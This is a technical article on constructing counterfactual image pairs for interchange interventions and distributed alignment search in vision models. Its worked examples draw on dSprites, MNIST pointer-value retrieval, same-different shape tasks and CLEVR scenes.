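# Constructing counterfactual image pairs for interchange interventions on vision models

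## Interchange interventions and the image pairs they need

In an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, the experimenter runs a neural network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out, and is mainly used there to test claims that a particular part of a network carries a particular concept. It shows whether the network uses the replaced values, whereas a statistical probe that recovers an object's colour from a layer shows only that the colour is readable there.

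In an interchange intervention on a vision model, the network runs on a base image while the experimenter replaces part of its state with state from a run on a source image. The choice of these two images limits what the experiment can show. If they differ only in colour, a changed output is evidence about colour, but if the lighting differs too, it may be evidence about lighting.

### How a vision model holds an image

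*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a position embedding, a second vector that marks the patch's location in the image. There is also a class token, which corresponds to no patch. In the "Base" size, each token consists of 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

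Every layer has two steps. Self-attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's previous value, so each patch has a running vector that an experimenter can save or replace at any layer. After the last layer, a classifier computes the label from the class token. The design has since spread widely. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares 25 such models, including CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv3, trained without labels.

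A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each value in a layer depends on a small neighbourhood in the layer before, and moving an object across the image shifts its pattern of values without otherwise changing it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these two properties hold in every layer of a convolutional network, whereas self-attention in a vision transformer is global. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes that a token can draw on the whole image after the first self-attention block.

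A token is a convenient unit to replace in an interchange intervention because its position stays fixed from the first layer to the last. But its contents stop being local almost immediately. By the middle layers, the token at a cup's position may hold information about the table, and background tokens may hold information about the cup.

### One intervention on a two-object image

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects in an image are the same. The objects are simple and appear on a white background, and each has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The right answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. They expressed their hypothesis about the network as a high-level model, which is a small causal model whose variables are human concepts. This model extracts each object's shape and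 colour, compares the shapes and the colours separately, and returns "same" if both match.

Suppose the base image shows a red cross on the left and a blue cross on the right, and the network correctly outputs "different". The source image shows a blue star and a green circle, for which the correct answer is also "different". The experimenter runs the network on the source image and saves the values of the blue star's tokens at, say, layer 3. The experimenter then runs the network on the base image again, replacing the colour component of the red cross's tokens at layer 3 with that of the blue star's tokens. The remaining layers compute a new output from the altered state.

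The same operation on the high-level model changes the first object's colour to blue and leaves everything else as it is in the base image. Both objects are now blue crosses, so the high-level model returns "same", which becomes the counterfactual label. If the network's new output is also "same", the pair counts as a success.

The correct answer for each image alone is "different". A replacement that did nothing would therefore leave the output at "different", and so would one that merely carried over the verdict on the source image. Lepori and colleagues deliberately built their source images this way. In a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on the task, swaps of colour and of shape succeeded in the first few layers, but success rates dropped to chance or below from layer 5 on. As a control, they took the replacement values from the wrong object in the source image, and the success rate did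 not rise above chance. This rules out the possibility that the useful values are in every object's tokens alike.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and distributed alignment search

A single success means little in a task with two possible answers, so researchers report a share over many pairs. Let $N$ be the network, $H$ the high-level model, $A$ the site (the part of the network that the experimenter replaces), $X$ the high-level variable that the site supposedly carries, and $D$ the set of tested pairs of a base image $b$ and a source image $s$. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

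$$\mathrm{IIA}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \,\big]$$

The left side of the equation in the brackets is the network's output on the base image when the site holds the value it takes on the source image. The right side is the counterfactual label. The bracket equals 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses essentially this form.

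Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if base and source are the same image in every pair, because the replacement then changes nothing. High accuracy does not guarantee high IIA, though. A post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9; on 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second should give 9 + 5 = 14. A network that always adds correctly but computes the total in another way may well return a different number.

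The site can also be a subspace of the activation vector rather than a whole token or a set of neurons. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also serves other concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to handle this. DAS rotates the vectors from both runs into a new coordinate system, copies $k$ of the new coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. The base vector $h_b$ becomes $h_b + WW^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$, where $h_s$ is the source vector and the $k$ perpendicular unit columns of $W$ span the swapped subspace. DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent on base and source pairs, training the outputs after the swap to match the counterfactual labels while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the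 paper's toy network, which computes "p and q", the two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Copying the first unit from the run on (true, true) into the run on (false, true) leaves the output at "false", although under the hypothesis it should change to "true". If the rotation is undone before the swap, the output matches the hypothesis in every such case.

In DAS, the image pairs determine which subspace the method finds and are also used to test it. Lepori and colleagues took their training, validation and test pairs from separate sets of images, which guards against a subspace that fits only particular images. This doesn't guard against a flaw in how the pairs are constructed, because all three sets of pairs are constructed the same way.

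### Minimal pairs in text and in images

The cleanest recipe changes one thing. Describe an image by a vector of concept values $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_K)$. Two images with concept vectors $z$ and $z'$ form a minimal pair for concept $j$ if

$$z'_j \neq z_j \quad \text{and} \quad z'_i = z_i \ \text{ for every } i \neq j$$

For the two-object images, the concepts are the shape and colour of each object, so $K = 4$. An image of a red cross beside a blue cross and an image of a blue cross beside a blue cross form a minimal pair for the first object's colour.

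Whether a pair counts as minimal depends on which concepts are listed. If the list leaves out lighting, two photographs that differ in both colour and lighting count as a minimal pair. In a minimal pair, replacing $z_j$ with $z'_j$ in the base image's vector gives exactly $z'$, so the counterfactual label always equals the source image's label. Such a pair is well suited to finding where a difference in colour travels through the network, but it cannot distinguish a site that carries colour from one that carries the network's final answer. Researchers discuss this weakness as label leakage. The blue star and green circle in the earlier example differ from the base image in several concepts, which is why the source label and the counterfactual label could differ.

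Minimal pairs are easy to write in text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Exchanging the landmark keeps the language, the grammar and the kind of question the same. An Italian version of the first prompt would change only the language, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would change only which fact the model has to retrieve. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the second prompt is as ordinary an input as the first, so the experiment can run in both directions. Even a minor edit to text can alter its meaning drastically, as *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) cautions, but the experimenter can see which word changed and where.

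Photographs are not labeled with their concepts, so someone has to decide what each one shows, and many of its properties have no natural name. Its pixels also covary. Turning a red car blue in a street scene means also changing its reflection in the wet road and the tint it casts on a nearby wall, or the picture will be physically inconsistent. Giving an image generator an edited caption does not avoid the problem. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a minor change to the caption can produce a significantly different image, and its pipeline needs an additional technique to keep the rest of the picture the same.

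The difference between two images is also harder to locate inside the network than the difference between two sentences. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Visual information in these models is spread across hundreds of image tokens, so the study intervenes at every token position, whereas comparable work on language models intervenes at the last one. Such a broad replacement carries over every difference between the two images, including unintended ones. When an intervention is less precisely targeted, its result depends more on how the images themselves differ.

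### The choice of pairs is open

Causal abstraction is the theory that connects a network to a high-level model. Its exact form requires the two to agree under every input and every corresponding intervention, which nobody can check for an image model. The 6,400 images in one of the same-different datasets already allow about 41 million ordered pairs, even without new source images. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which concerns only internal states that arise when the network processes actual inputs.

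The choice of inputs is still open. Pîslar and colleagues state that the theory "does not specify" which interventions to evaluate. In *Causal Abstraction*, the general definition of IIA by Geiger and colleagues includes a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher has to supply. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) includes the dataset of input pairs in the definition of abstraction itself. An IIA of 0.9 therefore depends on the hypothesis and the set of pairs as well as the network and the site, and a different set of pairs can give a very different number.

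*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in language models varies with the choice of input pairs. One experiment looked for the subspace in which Llama-3.1-8B encodes the language that people speak in a given city. IIA was 14.3% over all held-out pairs, but around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high figures are weak evidence that the subspace encodes language, because swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing. In another experiment, a small model evaluated the formula "(A and B) or C", and a site hypothesized to carry the final answer reached an IIA of about 0.78. The successes came mostly from inputs on which "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so a site that encodes only C gives the same results as one that encodes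 the final answer. Testing only such inputs would have produced a near-perfect score for a wrong hypothesis.

According to *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs under evaluation but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. Some benchmarks fix the pairs in advance. The one behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigns a fixed counterfactual input to each sample, so that entrants' scores are comparable. The fixed pairs may still be poorly chosen, and this mistake is usually easier to make with images.

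### What a pair has to provide

For an image pair to be usable, the experimenter must know the concept values of both images, positions in one image must correspond to positions in the other, and the predicted output must be one that would show that the intervention worked.

The concept values must be known because the counterfactual label comes from running the high-level model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that researchers therefore usually need the full high-level model before starting. They also need a value for each of its variables, not only the one they want to test. In the two-object example, the prediction "same" depends on both shapes and the second object's colour. A wrong annotation produces a wrong label, which lowers IIA for reasons unrelated to the network.

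The network should also get both images right. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps only pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images, and Li and colleagues likewise discard inputs that the model gets wrong, to separate a failed interpretation from an ordinary error. This filtering is sensible, but the resulting score describes the network only on inputs it already handles correctly.

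Corresponding positions matter because a token encodes its position as well as its content. Lepori and colleagues placed their objects so that each fills exactly one patch or exactly four, depending on the model's patch size. In the four-patch case, they shuffled the source patches while DAS was learning the subspace, so the top-right patch of one object might receive values from the bottom-left patch of the other. The swap could then succeed only if all four patches held information about the whole object. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler setup. Both images in each of its 197 pairs have a canvas of 768 by 768 pixels, which gives token sequences of equal length, and the replacement takes place at the last token of the prompt, which has the same index in both runs. Objects in ordinary photographs are harder to match. If a dog covers nine patches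 in one picture and fourteen in the next, no obvious rule determines which token should replace which.

The easiest requirement to overlook is that the predicted output should differ from the network's output on the base image. If the two are the same, a replacement with no effect counts as a success. A site that plays no part in the computation then scores the share of such pairs, so if 60 pairs in 100 predict no change, its IIA is 0.6. The prediction should preferably differ from the source image's label too, for the reason that minimal pairs illustrate. The addition example satisfies both conditions, since 14 is neither 9 nor 15. A task with only two answers can satisfy both only if base and source share a label and the swap should produce the other one, as in the same-different experiment.

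Tasks with more than two possible answers can also reveal partial effects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) moves object tokens between images in a vision transformer that counts objects. In one case with three objects, restoring a rectangle's token raised the predicted count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, a partial effect that a yes-or-no output would have hidden.

All three demands concern the images, so a pair can meet every one of them and the swap can still leave the network in an internal state that no real image would produce. The available methods differ in how much work it takes to meet these demands. They are easiest to meet when a program draws the images, because the program that sets the shape, colour and position of each object can also record them.

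## Digits and flat shapes drawn from known factors

When a program draws the images, the experimenter can make a minimal pair by choosing a value for each factor the program takes as a setting, drawing the base image, then changing one value and drawing again. Many programs also use random numbers, for instance to add noise or shift an object by a few pixels. The experimenter then uses the same random seed for both images, because otherwise the noise would change along with the concept. Even with the same seed, changing the number of objects may change how many random numbers the program uses, and everything it places afterwards can differ.

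### Picking pairs from dSprites

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of images drawn from known factors to test whether a model can recover those factors without labels. Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows one white shape on black. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, without noise, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

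The images are stored in a fixed order, so nobody has to draw anything to obtain a pair. Google's *dsprites reloading example* (2017) contains the code that turns factor values into an image number. Counting each factor from zero, with $s$ for shape, $c$ for scale, $o$ for orientation and $x$ and $y$ for position, the number is

$$n = 245{,}760\,s + 40{,}960\,c + 1{,}024\,o + 32\,x + y$$

The largest square at orientation zero in the middle of the canvas ($s=0$, $c=5$, $o=0$, $x=y=16$) is image 205,328. The heart with the same size, orientation and position is image 696,848. Each image has 2 + 5 + 39 + 31 + 31 = 108 partners that differ from it in exactly one factor, so the dataset contains about 80 million ordered minimal pairs.

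A complete grid is also useful when base and source differ in several factors. Suppose the base is a small heart on the left, the source is a large ellipse on the right, and the hypothesis is that a certain site encodes shape. After the swap, the network should behave as if it had received a small ellipse on the left. The grid contains this image, which would rarely be available in a dataset of photographs. The experimenter can therefore compare the output after the swap with both the network's output on the counterfactual image and the high-level model's prediction.

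### One picture with several labels

Images with different orientation labels can be identical, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) gives the example of a square at 90 degrees, which is identical to the square at 180 degrees. If an experimenter uses these two as a minimal pair for orientation, the base and source are the same image, so the swap replaces every value with itself and cannot change the output. The high-level model still predicts a new orientation, so the pair counts as a failure regardless of how the network works.

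If the duplicates are exact, a network that has to name one of the 40 orientations can only guess among four labels for a square and two for an ellipse. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed (1/4 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or about 58%, even if it reads every heart correctly. The 2021 study trained many kinds of network to predict all the factors and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On a random split of the original images, most of the better networks reached 70 to 95%. With only rotations below 90 degrees, most networks came close to 100%.

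Matthey and colleagues appear to contradict this in their documentation, where they write that they chose the steps between values so that all images differ in their pixels. Both accounts may be roughly right. The documentation gives the orientations as 40 values from 0 to 2π. If these are evenly spaced and include both ends, one step is 360/39, or about 9.2 degrees, and a quarter turn falls between two steps. Most of the square's duplicates would then be off by two to five degrees. But the first and last orientations would be the same angle, so even the heart would have one picture with two labels.

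On such a coarse grid, near-duplicates differ mainly in a few pixels along the edge. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) reports visible jagged edges in the original images, especially after rotation and rescaling. Its fix is to draw each shape on a 256-by-256-pixel canvas and shrink the image only after transforming the shape. Without this fix, a pair meant to differ only in orientation also differs in the jagged pattern along the shape's edge, and a network may be using that pattern.

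Researchers have repaired the orientation labels in two ways. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images, a quarter of the set. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose* (2021) keeps all the images and gives squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees a single label. (It also draws every shape in four colours so that colour can be tested, since the original shapes are all white.) Merged labels are fine for training a classifier, but the smaller set is better for interchange interventions. If the source is a square with a merged label and the base is a heart, the hypothesis does not determine which of four directions the heart should point after the swap.

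In the smaller set, a square at around 83 degrees, the top of the range, looks almost like a square at 0 degrees, although their labels are at opposite ends of the scale. *DSReg* (2026), which studies how to recover factors without labels, restricts orientation to a quarter turn and still treats dSprites as a stress test. In its experiments, a linear readout of the encoder recovered only about 53% of the variation in the factors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps a linear subspace, so it can miss a factor that a network uses but does not represent linearly.

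### Few interchange tests use dSprites

Published interchange interventions on dSprites appear to be rare. The closest work, *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov, 2024), trains a network called ArSyD rather than testing an ordinary classifier. ArSyD represents each factor of an object by a separate vector. It trains on pairs of images, from a modified dSprites and other datasets, that differ in only one property. The network encodes both images, swaps their vectors for that property, and decodes the results. It is trained to make the image decoded from the altered base representation resemble the source image, and vice versa.

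This resembles an interchange intervention, but success here shows that training worked rather than revealing something about a network that learned another task. Also, because the two images agree in every other factor, the exchanged vector for size could carry position as well, and the exchange would still produce the right picture. Existing measures of how well a network separates factors assume that each coordinate of its code represents one factor. That does not hold for ArSyD, so Korchemnyi and colleagues propose two new measures. One depends on whether changing a single vector changes only one property of the reconstructed image, so it can also detect a vector that carries more than one factor.

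Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions*, used one-factor pairs to train a network that edits its internal code to turn the first image of a pair into the second. The replacement values therefore come from a learned rule, not from another run. The network can also infer which factor changed. On dSprites it identified the right factor for 58% of pairs, and the right factor and direction for 44%. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered rooms, the figures were 90% and 83%. Gendron and colleagues cite the small size of the sprites as a reason for the lower dSprites scores. Ambiguous rotations may also have contributed, because a picture of a square doesn't show which way it has turned.

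### Handwritten digits that point to each other

The early interchange experiments on images used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The pointer-value retrieval task arranges four of these images in a 2 by 2 grid. The top-left digit is the pointer, which determines which of the other digits is the right answer. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 selects the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 selects the bottom-right.

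In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote this rule as a high-level model with a variable for each of the four digits. They split the output of an early layer of ResNet18, a convolutional network, into quadrants and assigned each one to the digit in the same quadrant of the image.

Suppose the base image shows 5 and 2 in the top row and 8 and 1 in the bottom row. The top-left digit, 5, is the pointer and selects the bottom left, so the answer is 8. The source image shows 9 and 4 above 3 and 6, and its answer is 6. Replacing the top-left quadrant of the base run with that of the source run should change the pointer to 9. The answer then becomes the base image's bottom-right digit, so the counterfactual label is 1, which differs from both original answers. Replacing the bottom-left quadrant instead should give 3.

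Geiger and colleagues used such swaps to train the network as well as to test it. In interchange intervention training (IIT), the network runs on the base image with a quadrant from the source run, and the counterfactual label serves as the correct answer. In the notation for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the training minimises

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b),\; N_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big)$$

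where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for a classifier. The weights below the replaced quadrant receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run. The paper proves that if this error is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network. A toy example shows why ordinary training is not enough: a small network computes "p and q" correctly for all four inputs, yet 6 of its 32 possible swaps give the wrong result. A single IIT step corrects all six without changing any of the ordinary answers.

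For the digit task, the training images never had 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test images contained these combinations. All figures below are percentages.

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
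| Also predicting each digit from its quadrant | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Extra images with exchanged quadrants | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT, also predicting each digit | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT without swaps between different positions | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

The last row comes from a variant in which a top-left quadrant could replace only another top-left quadrant. In full IIT, a quadrant could also replace one at a different position, so training included internal states for a 1 at the top right even though no training image had a 1 there. Removing those swaps eliminated the benefit on the test images but left IIA on the training images almost perfect, so whether the network learned a general rule depended on the choice of pairs and positions.

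The standard network's 88.8% should be compared with 63%, not with the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Many swaps replace a digit that the pointer does not select, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the digits are evenly distributed and pairs are random, the answer should stay the same in about 63% of swaps. A network that gets every base image right would therefore score about 63% even if the swaps had no effect on its output.

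Exchanging quadrants requires no access to the inside of the network. Geiger and colleagues cut a quadrant out of one picture, pasted it into another and used the high-level model to label the result. This works because the four digits are separate images. The method brought IIA on the test images to 92%. They attribute the network's modular structure to convolution, which keeps information near where it entered. They also found that layers near the output were ineffective intervention sites for this task.

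### A digit brings its handwriting along

Replacing a handwritten 2 with a 3 also changes the handwriting, because the 3 comes from another drawing, often by another person, and may be thicker, smaller or more slanted. A program can record that the digit changed from 2 to 3, but it has no setting to keep the handwriting the same.

In pointer-value retrieval this does not make the label wrong, since the right answer depends only on which digits are present, but it limits what the test can show. A quadrant of an early layer may hold a near-copy of the image beneath it, strokes included. Swapping that near-copy would pass the test as well as swapping an abstract "3", so high IIA shows that the quadrant holds the information needed to identify the digit, but not that the network has already identified it. A source with the same digit in different handwriting would add a check that the answer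 does not change. The problem is worse when a visible property correlates with the digit's identity, as in audits with coloured digits.

In 2022 the experimenters had to decide by hand which quadrant carried which variable, but DAS, introduced a year later, learns the subspace from the pairs. *CAuSE* (2025) applies the IIT loss in a system that explains the decisions of multimodal classifiers in natural language. It compares the full output probabilities of two networks under matching interventions. *CAuSE* reverses the usual names for the inputs, so the "base" supplies the frozen value and the network then runs on the "source".

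How to form the pairs remained an open question. In another of their tasks, where a network follows written commands on a grid, Geiger and colleagues noticed that the way they paired examples affected performance, and they left the reason to future research.

### Two objects, same or different

The red and blue crosses that illustrated an interchange intervention come from Lepori and colleagues, whose study is still the best guide to building pairs from drawn shapes. It grew out of earlier work that examined only the behaviour of networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects were the same, meaning identical in every pixel. In their coloured set, any two objects that were not the same differed in colour, texture and shape at once.

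A network can solve that set without using shape. To find out which properties their networks compared, Tartaglini and colleagues made eight more test sets, covering every combination of matching and differing colour, texture and shape. A CLIP vision transformer with perfect accuracy on the ordinary images labelled 89% of pairs "same" when colour and texture matched but shape did not. A high-level model that compares shapes would have been wrong for this network. Behavioural tests like these are easy to run and can reveal such a mismatch before any intervention.

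Lepori and colleagues blocked several such shortcuts. Two of their 256 objects count as different even if only one property differs. The program also adds noise to the colours. For a red object, it draws each pixel's red, green and blue values from normal distributions centred on 233, 30 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. It draws new values for every image, so two red crosses never match pixel by pixel and the network cannot succeed by comparing single pixels.

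The objects measure about 28 by 28 pixels, or 21 by 21 for the model with 14-pixel patches. The program shifts each object randomly inside its patch or block of four patches, so its exact position varies but its tokens are still easy to find. The training, validation and test sets each contain 3,200 "same" and 3,200 "different" images.

The study compared vision transformers pretrained in five ways and one that was not pretrained. After fine-tuning, the CLIP and DINOv2 models answered correctly on more than 99% of test images, and the model without pretraining did so on 80.5%.

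A harder task, relational match-to-sample, puts two pairs of objects in each image. The network has to judge whether each pair is the same or different, and then whether the two judgements agree. An image with two matching crosses and two matching stars is "same", and so is an image in which neither pair matches. CLIP and DINOv2 reached about 98%, while the model without pretraining stayed at chance.

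### How the counterfactual pairs work

For the simpler task, the construction starts from an image whose two objects differ only in the property under study, such as the red and blue crosses. The swap should change the answer for this image to "same". Copying the source's answer, which is "different", could not produce that change.

In the reverse direction, the base image has two matching objects, such as two red crosses, and the source image has two matching objects in another colour. The answer for both images is "same". Putting the source colour into one of the red crosses should change the answer to "different". The study generated 2,000 such pairs per split for each property to be isolated.

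Besides the rotation, DAS learned a separate mask for each layer and property to select which rotated dimensions to swap. When an object fills four patches, the same rotation and mask apply to all four. The program shuffled the source patches only while DAS was learning. In the final test, each patch of one object replaced the patch in the same position in the other, such as top-right for top-right, so the test was less demanding than the training.

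The swap is expected to change the answer in every pair, so a swap that has no effect scores 0%, not 50%. Any result well above 50% must come from something the swap carried over. This baseline is much stricter than the one in the digit task.

### What the swaps found, layer by layer

In CLIP, swaps succeeded only before layer 5, and changing shape or colour did not disturb the other property. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other models showed this separation less clearly.

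Attention patterns may explain why the later swaps failed. Lepori and colleagues measured, over 1,000 images, how much each attention head moved information within an object, between the two objects, or to the background. Attention within an object peaked at layer 3 and attention between the objects at layer 6, after which nearly all attention from the object tokens went to the background. By then the comparison has apparently begun or finished, so changing the colour at the object's own position comes too late. Because the swaps and the attention patterns are separate measurements, their agreement makes the two-stage account more credible than either would alone.

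The control that used the wrong source object did not score above chance, but it could not have scored zero either. When the source contains two matching green stars, swapping in the colour of the "wrong" star still makes a pair of red crosses different, because both stars are green. When the base has to change from "different" to "same", only the right object supplies the matching colour. Even a perfectly specific site can therefore produce the expected answer on half of the control pairs, so only the pairs whose answer should become "same" test whether the site is specific.

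Lepori and colleagues point out a flaw in their own image pairs for the relational task. The source image is the base image with one object edited, and that object belongs to the pair that the swap does not alter. If that pair matched before the edit, the edit breaks the match and reverses the source image's overall answer. The counterfactual label is then the same as the source's label, so a site that only carries the final answer passes the test.

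Both pairs match in a quarter of the images, and the leak always occurs in these. Exactly one pair matches in half of the images, and the edited object belongs to that pair half of the time. Neither pair matches in the remaining quarter, and there is no leak. The total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so copying the answer succeeds on about half of the image pairs and gives the wrong result on the rest.

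This may explain why scores on the relational task stay around 50% in the deeper layers, but it cannot explain early-layer scores well above that. It also makes a 50% score hard to interpret, because a site that carries the final answer would score the same as one whose replacement makes the output random. Scoring the leaky and clean pairs separately would distinguish the two, because the site that carries the final answer would succeed on nearly all of the leaky pairs and almost none of the clean ones.

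### Colours that no object had

Once DAS has found the subspace for colour, an experimenter can put any vector into it, including one that no source image produced. Lepori and colleagues used this to test whether the network compares colours in general or only recognises the 16 it was trained on. For example, in an image with a red cross and a blue cross, they put the same new vector into the colour subspace of both. If the comparison is general, the answer should change to "same". Putting two different new vectors into a matching pair should change it to "different". The intervention has to alter both objects because a new colour in only one would not match the other.

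Of the four kinds of new vector, sums of the vectors from two real objects worked best, and averages of two real vectors worked somewhat less well. Vectors with each dimension drawn separately from the range of real values had limited success, and vectors of pure random noise had none. All four kinds did best in layers 2 and 3. The network can therefore compare colours and shapes it has not encountered, but only if they are mixtures of ones it has. The failures are harder to interpret, because a random vector may disrupt the later layers in ways unrelated to how they compare colours.

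For the relational task, the study also looked for an intermediate same-different judgment in the network. It trained a linear probe to read "same" or "different" from a pair's tokens, then added the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably reversed the judgment in CLIP. As expected, adding the direction for the judgment the pair already had changed little. In deeper layers, the probe could still read the judgment, but adding the direction no longer worked, so a network may not be using information at a site even when a probe can read it there. DINOv2 behaved like CLIP, but the intervention worked much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE models.

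A further experiment trained the models on only 32 of the 256 objects, with two colours for each shape, and tested them on new combinations. Models with higher swap accuracy also generalised better. This is only a correlation across six models, and the two that did best also had the most pretraining data.

An extra training penalty pushed shape and colour into separate halves of a model's token vectors. Training from scratch with this penalty raised accuracy from 76.5% to 94.6% on ordinary test images and from 76.0% to 86.1% on unseen combinations. As in the work on digits, imposing the structure of the high-level model improved the network and made it easier to interpret.

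### From drawn shapes towards photographs

The models in these experiments had all been trained or fine-tuned on the task under study, and the objects were flat. More recent studies run the same kind of test on general vision-language models. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* replaces the state of the last prompt token at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and records the model's scores for the counts 1 to 9. The wider range of answers makes interventions less likely to succeed by chance.

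The study also repeats the swap with an unrelated image matched for prompt, topic and both counts. If the effect persists, it does not depend on the details of one picture. This check covers only 12 pairs at six layers. The model also forms its answer at the last token, so a success in a late layer may mean only that the swap transferred the answer. Lepori's pairs remain the stronger test of what a site represents.

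With drawn pairs, the experimenter knows every listed factor, can change one at a time, and can choose the source so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. This control does not help determine whether the same site carries colour when the network processes a photograph.

Lepori and colleagues used 1,024 photorealistic images made with the 3D modelling program Blender. Tartaglini and colleagues had earlier used a set of the same design. Each image shows two of 16 three-dimensional objects on a table in a sunlit room. Every pair of objects appears in eight arrangements seen from four camera angles. The textures of the table and wall vary. The objects are rotated at random and can partly hide one another, so even two copies of the same object do not match pixel by pixel.

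Without any training on these realistic images, the CLIP model answered 93.9% of them correctly. All the other models were near chance, including DINOv2 at 48.0%, although it had done as well as CLIP on the flat shapes. DINOv2's attention patterns still showed roughly the same two stages. Because a network can show these stages and still answer incorrectly, the attention patterns are weak evidence that CLIP solves the realistic images in the same way as the flat ones.

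The study reports only accuracy and attention for the photorealistic set, though swaps would be better evidence. The design that made the flat shapes convenient doesn't apply to these images, where nearer objects cover more patches than distant ones, objects may be partly hidden, and an object's tokens also carry information about the table and the light. Moving a colour from one object to another would first require a rule for which patches correspond.

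## Rendered three-dimensional scenes

A renderer computes an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene. If the experimenter changes one entry in the description and renders again, the second image has the same camera and layout as the first. An object that changes only in colour or material then covers the same patches in both images, so the experimenter doesn't need a rule for which token replaces which.

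*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced scenes for testing how well models answer questions about images. Several later studies edit these scenes.

### From scene file to image

A CLEVR scene, rendered in Blender, contains three to ten objects on a bare ground plane. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder and has one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The scene file contains these attributes for every object, along with its rotation and its position in space and in the image.

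According to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the generator's documentation, the program loads a base scene with the ground, a camera and several lights, and shifts the camera and lights by small random amounts. It then places the objects one by one at random positions, with a minimum distance between them. To find hidden objects, it renders the scene once without lighting, with a different flat colour for each object, and counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must have at least 100 visible pixels.

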